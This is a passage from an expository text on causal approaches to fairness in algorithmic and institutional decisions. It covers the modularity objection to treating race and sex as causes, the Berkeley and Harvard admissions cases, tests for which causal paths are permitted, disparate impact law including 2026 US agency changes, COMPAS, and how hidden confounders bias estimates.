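An analyst separates the direct and indirect effects of sex by changing $A$ in one equation but not in the other. This assumes modularity, meaning that someone could in principle alter one mechanism without disturbing the other. The argument against modularity has four steps.

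1. A diagram with separate nodes for sex and department choice treats them as distinct things, connected by mechanisms that could change one at a time.
2. As a social status, sex consists partly of the patterns that the diagram presents as its effects, such as the expectation that men rather than women study mathematics.
3. Changing those patterns therefore changes what sex is, and may change how it affects everything else.
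4. So the direct and indirect effects in the diagram do not correspond to separate mechanisms in the world.

The second step is the controversial one, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce it with a comparison to religion. They think it would be wrong to draw a causal arrow in either direction between being Catholic and believing in papal infallibility, because the belief is part of what Catholicism is. A cause comes before its effect, but the parts of a thing exist at the same time as the thing, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom do in a molecule of water.

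Individual Catholics can doubt the Pope or skip Mass. But suppose all Catholics stopped attending Mass on Sundays and went to a synagogue on Saturdays. If the diagram were modular, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and all its other effects would stay the same, which is hard to believe.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind, but most people would not consider this morally equivalent to rejecting women. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways, the officer's conduct would start to look like discrimination. They conclude that the social patterns shown as indirect effects in a causal diagram are what make the direct effect discriminatory.

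This explains well why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong, but it does not prove the second step. A history of exclusion could make a rejection worse without being part of what it is to be a woman, just as an earlier assault can make a later threat more serious without being part of the threat.

The third step is easier to support. Suppose an admissions committee thinks of mathematics as a male subject and lowers each woman's chance of admission by half a percentage point for every point by which men's share of applicants exceeds 50%. If men make up 80% of applicants, each woman loses 15 percentage points. Now suppose an analyst measures this direct effect and uses it to predict what would happen if women applied as often as men. The analyst would still subtract 15 points, even though the penalty would then be zero.

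However, one woman's choice of department hardly changes men's share of the applicants, so 15 points still correctly measures how the committee treated her. Failures of modularity like this one undermine forecasts about social reform more than findings about a single decision. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relationships and that individual cases matter only as evidence about those relationships, though a court hearing one applicant's complaint would probably disagree.

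### Diagrams of what makes up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers draw constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make up a category such as sex. A causal diagram helps answer questions such as what share of women a university would admit if applicants reported a random sex on their forms. A constitutive diagram would help answer how the social meaning of being a woman would change if one of its elements changed, for example if people no longer thought of mathematics as male. People could then debate whether a university that acts on that association does wrong.

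The proposal gives an auditor much less guidance than a causal diagram does. The 2020 paper does not settle how to decide which features are constitutive, and it says that a separate moral theory must determine which uses of a category are wrong. An auditor could not use a constitutive diagram to calculate how much of a gap in approvals is due to a bank's conduct. Disagreements about what sex consists of may also be no easier to resolve than disagreements about causal diagrams.

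### What people perceive when they perceive race

Rubin and the legal scholar James Greiner suggested avoiding the problem of manipulation by treating the decision-maker as the subject of the experiment and the perception of a candidate's race as the treatment. For example, an experimenter can change what a prosecutor believes about a defendant's race without changing the defendant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that the same difficulty arises with the prosecutor's perception of race.

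They imagine an anthropologist who studies a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts, who moves her lips and waves a stick. If the hat and warts convey only that the woman is a witch, viewers see the same action in both scenes. But they may see a witch casting a spell in one scene and a woman talking to herself in the other. The anthropologist has to find out what they believe about witches before she can say what her experiment compares.

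Similarly, in research that the 2024 paper cites, psychologists found that people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. The paper concludes that race shapes how people interpret everything else they learn about someone.

Researchers usually write the average effect of perceived race on charging decisions as

$$E[\,Y(D=b,\ X=x) - Y(D=w,\ X=x)\,].$$

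Here $Y$ is whether the prosecutor files charges, $D$ is the race the prosecutor perceives ($b$ for Black, $w$ for white), and $X$ is the rest of the file, such as prior arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace $x$ with $bx$ in the first term and $wx$ in the second, to show that the prosecutor reads the file as a Black or a white person's record. The two formulas describe the same pairs of files, so an experiment would yield the same number under both, but researchers should interpret that number differently. The ordinary formula also allows a record's effect to depend on race.

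Suppose police arrest people for one in five offences in group 1 and one in ten in group 0. If a defendant from each group has two prior arrests, a prosecutor who knows these rates would infer about 10 past offences for the defendant from group 1 and about 20 for the one from group 0. Matching defendants on their records therefore makes their likely conduct unequal, and vice versa. If the prosecutor charges group 0 defendants more often than group 1 defendants with the same record, whether this is discrimination depends on whether we should compare defendants with equal records or equal conduct.

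Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this objection to *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022), in which Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their case files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that race had little effect on these decisions, but noted that they had not measured discrimination in earlier arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that those arrests also shape what race means to a prosecutor, so a study of charging decisions cannot treat them as a separate stage.

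They argue that anyone who reads similar charging rates as evidence of equal treatment has assumed that people with equal records deserve equal treatment. They don't claim that the prosecutors discriminated. Their criticism applies even if race is nothing more than ancestry and appearance, because the researcher still has to choose between equal records and equal conduct.

### Changing the signals of race

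Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but denies that it therefore consists of the signs by which people recognise it. Similarly, a painting's authenticity affects its price only because of how people value art. A researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original to test this effect, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, even though authenticity is more than the label in the catalogue.

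Experiments with job applications work the same way. Let $C$ be the applicant's race, $S$ the name on the application and $Y$ the employer's response, with $C \to S \to Y$. An ordinary intervention on $S$ would cut its link to $C$ by choosing the name without regard to race. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the experimenter gives $S$ the value it would probably have had if $C$ had been different. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information that a different race would have produced.

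This reply rejects the second step of the modularity argument, at least for names. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) doubt that it extends to a whole causal diagram, because Weinberger would then have to count education, wealth and social subordination as signals of race too. That would reduce race to little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

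Weinberger also suggests that discrimination requires an accurate perception of race, so an employer who rejected a white applicant, mistakenly believing the applicant was Black, would not have racially discriminated. Many people will find this hard to accept. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue that such an applicant can be a victim of racial discrimination because the wrong is acting on the racial meaning.

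Weinberger concedes that signal manipulation sometimes fails. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Clinton's lines and copied her gestures while a woman played Donald Trump. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one. This result does not settle whether sexism hurt Clinton, because audiences may judge a smiling man differently from a smiling woman. A better experiment would adjust the smiles, and then perhaps the tone of voice, the clothes and the jokes. Weinberger says that when the list of signals has no clear end, the claim that gender caused the reaction has no clear causal meaning.

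Scoring software avoids part of this problem because it receives a fixed list of inputs, and an auditor can change any of them and see how the score responds. But the auditor still has to decide which inputs to change. In Weinberger's example, an employer may use qualifications even though they carry information about race, and Weinberger acknowledges that this rests on a normative assumption.

### Race as a summary of more specific features

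Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist of things such as appearance, ancestry, names and education. They argue that the modularity problem arises only if race and its parts must appear in the same causal model.

Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in another, because it is red. No one could change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so a model with an arrow from colour to shade would violate modularity. But each model works well separately. An alignment connects them by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

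The alignment is causally consistent if two procedures always give the same answer:

1. Change the shade in the detailed model, then translate the result into the simpler model.
2. Translate the change of shade into a change of colour, then make that change in the simpler model.

Changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. Similarly, one model could contain race and another the features that make it up. Race causes worse treatment if changing those features enough to change a person's race also changes how others treat them. This reply rejects the assumption, in the first step of the modularity argument, that a causal analysis must put everything in one diagram, and it does not dispute the second step.

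The reply works only if different ways of changing race have similar effects. Suppose that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on an application lowers the chance of an interview by three points, while replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by one. If both count as changes of race, "the effect of race" could be either number or some average of the two. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, but acknowledge it is an open question whether any plausible account of race achieves even that across different settings.

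Even with a consistent alignment, someone has to choose the comparison. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the majority's holds fixed the sex of the people he is attracted to, while the dissenters' holds fixed his being gay.

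A similar question arises if researchers send a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts and make-up. Mossé and colleagues, drawing on Hu's *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, say that the researchers can hold clothing fixed without claiming that it is unrelated to gender. The researchers might want to compare a man who defies expectations about dress with a woman who meets them. Whether that is the right comparison is partly a moral question.

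Mossé and colleagues also try to bring constitutive explanation into the causal framework. Suppose a girl named Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This could mean that her parents would let her watch if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. For race, they call these attribute discrimination and norm discrimination. An analyst can represent the second by changing the alignment, so that different features make up the category. So a causal model can express Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question about changing a group's social meaning. Answering it would be much harder, because it requires knowing how people would behave in a society with different norms.

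### Keeping the person's group fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid changing anyone's race. Joshua Loftus also co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness. The three use backtracking counterfactuals to ask what would explain a different decision for a person who stays in the same group. These counterfactuals leave every equation in the model intact and change the background factors instead. The Metro question was awkward because we had to change earlier events to answer it, but backtracking counterfactuals change earlier conditions by design.

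In their example, an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications are above a threshold. Suppose qualifications have a standard normal distribution in both groups and the threshold is 0.

1. Decide which factors a person could change, such as qualifications, and keep the others, including group, as they are.
2. Consider the possible values of the changeable factors, weighted by how likely they are.
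3. Keep only the values that would lead to a job offer, and compare the groups.

Majority applicants receive an offer whatever their qualifications, so the average qualification value that leads to an offer is 0. That average is about 0.8 for minority applicants, who receive an offer only if their value is above 0. The auditor has found that the groups have different opportunities without asking what a minority applicant would have been like in the majority group.

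The method does not require modularity because nobody intervenes on a mechanism. It is therefore compatible with most of the objection, except the conclusion that causal models cannot help. It still requires correct equations, including any that link group membership to qualifications. It also does not show whether the employer would have hired a rejected applicant if they had belonged to the other group, which is the question the applicant is likely to ask.

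The auditor also has to make a moral choice about how to measure opportunity. Suppose the employer now applies the same qualification threshold of 0 to everyone, but earlier prejudice has lowered minority applicants' qualifications by one point. Both groups need qualifications above 0, but minority applicants need to exceed 1 on the background factors that produce those qualifications. Bynum and colleagues let the analyst decide which variables capture opportunity, much as path-specific fairness lets the analyst decide which paths to permit.

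### What this means for path-specific fairness

Path-specific criteria depend most on where an attribute ends and its effects begin. The construction agency in the earlier example accepted the effect of sex on strength, except for strength lost through career breaks. This treats career breaks as an effect of sex. Someone persuaded by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might say that society's expectation that women will raise children is part of what it is to be a woman. The variable for sex would then include career breaks, and the same equations would split the 31-point gap in hiring differently.

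| | Career breaks as an effect of sex | Career breaks as part of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effect, through the strength test | −15 points | −17 points |
| Forbidden effect, by all other routes | −16 points | −14 points |
| Total | −31 points | −31 points |

Two points move from the forbidden to the permitted effect because the agency can no longer separate strength lost during a career break from other differences in strength between men and women. The applicants and the agency's decisions have not changed. To keep counting those two points as forbidden, an analyst has to give career breaks a separate node again, which assumes that someone could change career breaks without changing the rest of gender. Mossé and colleagues' method allows this in the more detailed model, provided the features in that model are modular.

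Counterfactual fairness leads to the same result in both columns, because it rules out the full 31 points. It requires a different distinction, between a person's group and the background factors that stay the same when the group changes. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues treated knowledge as one of these factors. Kohler-Hausmann's argument about Eddie Murphy is a reason to doubt that knowledge would stay the same, because she thinks living as a Black man in the United States shaped every aspect of the person he became.

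## Which causal paths should count as unfair

Path-specific fairness requires someone to decide which effects of race or sex on a decision are acceptable. Researchers have debated that choice mostly through one case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. They broadly agree on why Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, but disagree about whether the reason was fair.

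### What happened at Berkeley

For that autumn, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to 101 departments, and Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. According to *What data does not tell us* (Sutherland, 2018), the university feared lawsuits and bad publicity and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look into the figures. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) found that few departments admitted men and women at significantly different rates, and that about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. Once the analysis allowed for some departments being harder to get into than others, the data showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

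The overall gap was 9.7 percentage points, but Plečko and Bareinboim give it as 14, which matches the gap in the six largest departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, use those departments as a textbook example.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
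| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Department choice is a mediator because an applicant's sex can influence where they apply, and where they apply affects their chance of admission. It can't be a confounder, since choosing a department doesn't affect an applicant's sex.

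Freedman and colleagues calculated that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted. But the size of the women's advantage depends on whose applications we use. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, the women's overall rate would have been 30.2% instead of 30.4%. If each department had admitted men at its rate for women, the men's overall rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.6%. The two estimates differ mainly because department A, which was much more likely to admit women, received few applications from them.

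The tiny effect in the first calculation is an average of effects in opposite directions, because departments C and E were slightly more likely to admit men. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* warns about this kind of cancellation.

### Why women applied there, and why there were few places

Judea Pearl reads the case as a question about the direct effect of sex. He imagines that all the women keep their choice of department but state on the form that they are male. If their chances of admission would have stayed the same, the departments did not discriminate. *Fair Enough?* follows this reading and concludes that the whole disparity came from applicants' choice of department.

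Even this limited conclusion assumes that no unrecorded factor affected both department choice and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that an applicant's state of residence might have affected both. Women who applied to male-dominated departments in 1973 may also have been better qualified than the men who applied there. If so, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

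Other writers accept the finding about departments and ask why women applied where they did. Bickel and colleagues themselves wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* grants that applicants had some say in where they applied. But they did not control the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of female role models, so the outcome could be unfair even if every admissions committee was fair.

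People who defend the gap as the result of women's choices also have to explain why the departments women chose had so few places for their applicants. The indirect effect requires both a link from sex to department and a link from department to admission. If each of the six departments had admitted 39% of its applicants, the gap would have disappeared without anyone applying to a different department. Women's upbringing may explain the first link, but universities and their funders have considerable control over the second.

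Admission rates can differ between departments for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of laboratories or the demand for graduates. But a university might also underfund a field because it undervalues work that attracts women. Pearl's direct effect would still be zero, because the prejudice would affect applicants only through their choice of department, a path that most analyses of Berkeley treat as fair. Admissions records alone cannot show whether this happened.

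### Four tests for a permitted path

People may judge the department path fair or unfair by any of four criteria: personal choice, relevance to the task, the decision-maker's responsibility, and historical injustice. These criteria can conflict, as they do for prior arrests, which courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

A personal-choice test permits effects that result from people's own decisions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* connects this test to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair when they come from circumstances outside a person's control. It also cites research in which most participants supported redistribution, but the degree depended on how much control people had over their situation.

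Taken strictly, this test forbids the department path in the Berkeley case, even though applicants chose their departments. The path carries only the part of the choice that sex explains, and nobody chooses their sex. The same reasoning rules out every effect of the protected attribute, as counterfactual fairness does. Anyone defending the department path needs a weaker test, such as one that counts a choice as free unless somebody restricted it.

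Under a relevance test, a decision-maker may use a variable that matters for the task. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of an employer who may consider candidates' community service but not their home address, even if political beliefs affect both. They call community service an explaining variable and home address a proxy. Department choice easily passes the test, since a department can fill only its own places.

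Prior arrests also pass if they help predict the outcome the court cares about, which could be rearrest or crime. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood can produce both earlier and later arrests, so prior arrests may predict rearrest better than they predict crime. Binkyte and colleagues also consider a path acceptable if it contains at least one explaining variable. If prior arrests count as one, the path from race through police stops to arrests and then to the risk score is acceptable under this rule, however biased the stops were.

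Under a responsibility test, a causal path is unfair if the decision-maker created the mechanism behind it. The result can depend on who counts as the decision-maker. An admissions committee did not shape its applicants' upbringing and may not set the number of places, but the university may well set that number. A judge did not make the earlier arrests, but judges and police both act for the state. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes police who stop people of one race more often and then use the resulting drug records to justify further stops. Those police fail the test because they produced the records themselves, whereas a private employer who used the same records would pass.

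The historical injustice test counts a path as unfair if past wrongs explain the effect, whoever committed them. It rules out the effect of biased policing on arrests, and also the department path if women's upbringing unjustly limited their choices. The main difficulty is that injustice has also affected schooling, wealth and health, so the test may leave a decision-maker with few usable variables and make them compensate for harm that others caused.

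| Test | Department choice | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | Permitted only if gendered upbringing is compatible with a free choice | Permitted only for differences that come from freely chosen offending |
| Relevance to the task | Permitted | Permitted if arrests predict the outcome the court cares about |
| Responsibility | Permitted for a committee, doubtful for a university that sets the number of places | Permitted for an employer, doubtful for a court, forbidden for police who made biased stops |
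| Historical injustice | Forbidden if the upbringing was unjust | Forbidden for differences that come from biased policing |

The disagreement about department choice is mostly moral, because people who stress relevance and people who stress injustice can agree on what happened. Much of the disagreement about prior arrests is factual, because people differ over how much arrest rates reflect offending rather than policing. An analyst could give offences and arrests separate nodes and treat only the effect of policing as unfair, but this would require data on offences that never led to an arrest, which police records don't include.

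Agreeing that a path is unfair does not settle how much to correct for it. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) gives the example of Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart's average might be 3.9 if we adjust for the gap between Black and white pupils at Jamal's school, or 3.82 if we use the national gap and place the counterpart at a mostly white school nearby. Both gaps are real, so we cannot choose between the counterparts on causal facts alone.

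The essay concludes that people judge outcomes first and then label paths to match those judgements. Many diagrams probably are drawn this way, but labelling the paths can still lead people to reconsider a judgement. Someone who treats the effect of biased arrests on a bail decision as unfair should be able to explain why an employer may rely on school exclusions that arose in the same way. The essay accepts that drawing a diagram might help public debate.

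### Legal doctrines as causal effects

US law already distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without enough justification. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) describes how a disparate-impact claim proceeds:

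1. The person suing shows that a practice harms a racial minority disproportionately.
2. The company replies that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. This is the defence of business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by finding an alternative that serves the purpose and does less harm.

Plečko and Bareinboim translate disparate treatment into a direct effect of the attribute, and disparate impact into indirect and spurious effects that business necessity does not cover. Binkyte and colleagues also consider direct effects discriminatory, but say the effects of confounding should never count as discrimination. This difference can matter for postcodes, which *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* lists as an example of a confounder, while Binkyte and colleagues treat a home address as a mediator and an unacceptable proxy. If an analyst called postcodes confounders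 and ignored all spurious effects, a lender could reject whole neighbourhoods and the analyst would find no discrimination.

The translation helps organise evidence, but it departs from the law in several places. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on employment discrimination. It makes an employer liable if sex or race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Suppose an employer rejects a woman because she lacks a required licence and because she is a woman. The employer would also have rejected a man without the licence, so sex had no direct effect on the result, but it was still a motivating factor. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision anyway limits the remedies available to her, but does not make the employer's conduct lawful.

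Pearl, like Nabi and Shpitser, cites a 1996 appeals court opinion to support the direct-effect reading. The first *Disparate Causes* essay notes that legal scholars do not consider the opinion especially influential.

A direct effect can also be lawful. Title VII lets employers hire only women or only men when sex is a genuine requirement of the job, although it makes no such exception for race. The law can also treat an effect that runs through a mediator as direct discrimination. In the 1990 *Dekker* case, the European Court of Justice ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. In a causal diagram, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and the refusal. Likewise, a US lender that uses postcodes to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though race affects its decisions only through where people live.

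Disparate impact also concerns a different cause. Causal fairness criteria test whether race or sex affects the decision, while a court asks whether the employer's practice produced the disparity. For example, if an employer uses an interview and a strength test, a court would ask how much smaller the gap would be without the strength test. It could answer that without deciding why men and women differ in strength. A list of permitted and forbidden paths also doesn't obviously help identify a less harmful alternative. Two strength tests might affect women through the same path, but one could exclude far more of them without better predicting who can do the job.

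### Disparate impact in 2026

US agencies retreated from disparate impact during 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The opinion proposes three changes:

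- Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.
- Workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that external factors did not.
- Workers would have to identify a less harmful alternative that works equally well for the employer.

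The first change would permit the great majority of indirect effects. The second change favours the responsibility test over the historical injustice test, because an employer could blame a disparity on schools, police or other employers.

Other agencies took similar steps. ABC News reported in July that the Education Department would stop treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional (*Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission retreated from disparate impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). It argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw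 Disparate Impact Guidance*) and has revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*).

These steps mainly affect what the government enforces. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue on their own behalf unless the courts adopt the Justice Department's argument.

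EU law sets a higher standard of justification than the Justice Department wants. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, an employer may use a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) recommends conditional demographic parity as evidence of a disadvantage, and shows that most of Berkeley's disparity disappears within departments. A court that used this measure would still need one of the four tests to decide whether department is a legitimate category.

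### Business necessity as a range between two metrics

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* uses business necessity to explain why those two metrics conflict. An effect that business necessity covers must be as large in the prediction as in the real outcome, and any other effect must be zero in the prediction. Suppose two groups' actual rates of reoffending differ by 10 percentage points, of which 2 are direct, 5 indirect and 3 spurious.

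| Effects that business necessity covers | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Indirect and spurious | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The first row gives statistical parity. The last corresponds to predictive parity, which the most accurate possible prediction satisfies because it captures all the differences between the groups. The rows in between are compromises that neither metric describes. In the paper's tests of several options on the COMPAS data from Broward County, predictions came closest to statistical parity when no variables counted as business necessity. They came closest to predictive parity, and were most accurate, when both the confounders and the mediators counted.

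This explains the conflict between the metrics without removing it, since no prediction can satisfy both when reoffending rates differ between groups. The correspondence in the last row also depends on accuracy. If a forecaster gave each person their group's average risk plus a random number, the effects would have the right size on average, but people with the same score would reoffend at different rates in the two groups, which violates predictive parity.

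In the paper's main example, an imaginary hearing about COMPAS, the court allows predictions to reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups, which the paper treats as confounders. It prohibits predictions from reflecting direct effects of race or its effects through juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the rate for non-white defendants compared with white ones.

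| Effect | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two effects, which should be zero. It passes on the third, because the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that COMPAS violates both legal doctrines and that its own corrected predictions do not.

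The finding of disparate treatment is doubtful because, as with Nabi and Shpitser's estimate, the direct effect may come from inputs missing from the diagram. The finding about indirect effects depends on the court's ruling. If the court had allowed prior offences and the other mediators, the predictions would have needed an indirect effect of about 5.1 points, and the corrected predictions would have failed. That figure comes from recorded reoffending, so a court that permits the effect also accepts any bias in how police produced the records.

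A real court might well accept age but reject sex, which is itself a protected attribute. An analyst would then have to work out how much of the 3.2-point spurious effect comes from age and how much from sex, which requires assumptions about how the two are related. The paper allows for more detailed diagrams of this kind, but warns that the number of paths to check can become very large.

### The personal rating at Harvard

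Applicants at Berkeley chose the mediator themselves, but the disputed variable in a lawsuit against Harvard was a personal rating that admissions staff assigned. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued in 2014 and alleged discrimination against Asian American applicants. Harvard's staff rated every applicant on personal qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership, based on essays, recommendations and interviews. Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants on average, but lower personal ratings.

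Both sides hired economists to estimate the effect of race on admission. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race influenced it. He found a penalty against Asian American applicants. David Card, for Harvard, included the rating and found no statistically significant penalty overall.

In an invented example, 30% of white and 20% of Asian American applicants with similar records get a high personal rating, and a college admits 20% of applicants with a high rating and 5% of the rest. It therefore admits 9.5% of the white applicants and 8% of the Asian American ones. The gap is 1.5 points if the model leaves out the rating and zero if the model includes it. If staff marked Asian American applicants down because of race, the college caused the gap and 1.5 points is the right figure. If the ratings accurately reflect what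 was in the applicants' essays and letters, zero is right. You can't tell from these numbers which explanation is true, because they would be the same under both.

Card argued that the personal rating contains information about applicants that no other variable records, so omitting it would make differences in their files look like an effect of race. He also objected to dropping the rating on which Asian American applicants did worse while keeping the academic rating, on which they did better. Arcidiacono argued that controlling for a biased rating hides part of the discrimination. Jung and colleagues call these errors omitted-variable bias and included-variable bias, and a model can have both if the rating is partly accurate and partly biased.

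The economists disagreed about more than the rating. For example, Card's model included recruited athletes and the children of alumni, while Arcidiacono's preferred model left them out. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian American applicants at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. Controlling for the personal rating reduced this estimate by less than half.

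The trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019 and thought recommendations from teachers and school counsellors might explain some of the difference in personal ratings. If those letters were biased, Harvard would largely escape blame under the responsibility test, because other people wrote them, but not under the test of historical injustice. Even under the responsibility test, one could ask why Harvard gave the letters so much weight. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because of how it used race to admit a diverse class, and did not decide which economist had treated the personal rating correctly.

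## Whether causal fairness can be estimated when variables are hidden

Once people agree on which causal paths are unfair, they still have to estimate the effects along those paths. Causal estimates share a weakness with group metrics, which cannot distinguish between two causal explanations that produce the same data. If the explanations differ only in variables nobody recorded, causal estimates cannot distinguish between them either. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) warns that a wrong causal model is a new source of bias.

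### A hidden cause of savings and approval

The earlier example of thrift, the unrecorded trait that affects both savings and loan officers' decisions, shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of each group is thrifty. Employers pay group 1 better, so 90% of its thrifty members and 60% of the others have savings, compared with 60% and 20% in group 0. The bank ignores group membership. It approves 10% of applicants who have neither savings nor thrift. Savings raise the approval rate by 20 percentage points, and thrift raises it by 60. An auditor who cannot see thrift finds the following.

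| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with savings | 40% | 75% |
| Approval rate with savings | 75% | 66% |
| Approval rate without savings | 30% | 22% |
| Overall approval rate | 48% | 55% |

The bank does not directly discriminate against group 1, but group 1 still does eight or nine points worse than group 0 at equal savings, which looks like discrimination. Saving was harder for group 0, so its members are more often thrifty than members of group 1 with the same savings (75% versus 60% among savers, and 33% versus 20% among people without savings). The standard decomposition therefore gives a direct effect of −8.4 points and an indirect effect of 15.4, but the true figures are 0 and 7.

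The same hidden trait could also conceal discrimination. If the bank gave every member of group 1 an eight-point bonus, the two groups' approval rates would be 75% and 74% among applicants with savings, and 30% in both groups among those without, so the auditor would find almost no direct effect.

The error arises when the auditor compares people with equal savings, so data on more applicants would not remove it. Assigning people to groups at random, if that were possible, would not remove it either, because thrift is already equally common in both groups.

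### What each kind of effect requires

The auditor's two errors cancel, so the total effect of seven points is correct. Estimating average effects requires the fewest assumptions, and estimating effects on individuals requires the most.

| Quantity | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Average effect of group on decision | No unrecorded variable affects both group and decision |
| Average direct and indirect effects | In addition, no unrecorded variable affects the mediator together with the group or the decision |
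| Effect on a particular person | Equations that state what would happen to the same person in each group |

Analysts who adjust for recorded variables also need comparable people in both groups. Direct and indirect effects combine one group's treatment with the savings a person would have in the other group. No experiment can show both at once, so the analyst has to assume how they are related.

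Individual effects are even harder to estimate. Suppose researchers could assign the group at random and confirmed the approval rates of 48% and 55%. The share of applicants whose decision depends on their group could still be anything from 7% to 97%. At one extreme, belonging to group 1 helps 7% of applicants and hurts nobody. At the other, it helps 52% and hurts 45%. An analyst who writes equations in which group 1 membership never hurts anyone will get 7%, but every other figure in that range fits the data equally well.

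In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for medical treatments and social programmes rather than for race or sex. They ask what share of people a treatment makes worse off along each causal path. In one of their examples, nobody is worse off overall, yet the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half.

Since the data cannot give an exact share, they calculate bounds:

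1. Estimate the distribution of outcomes under each of the two conditions being compared.
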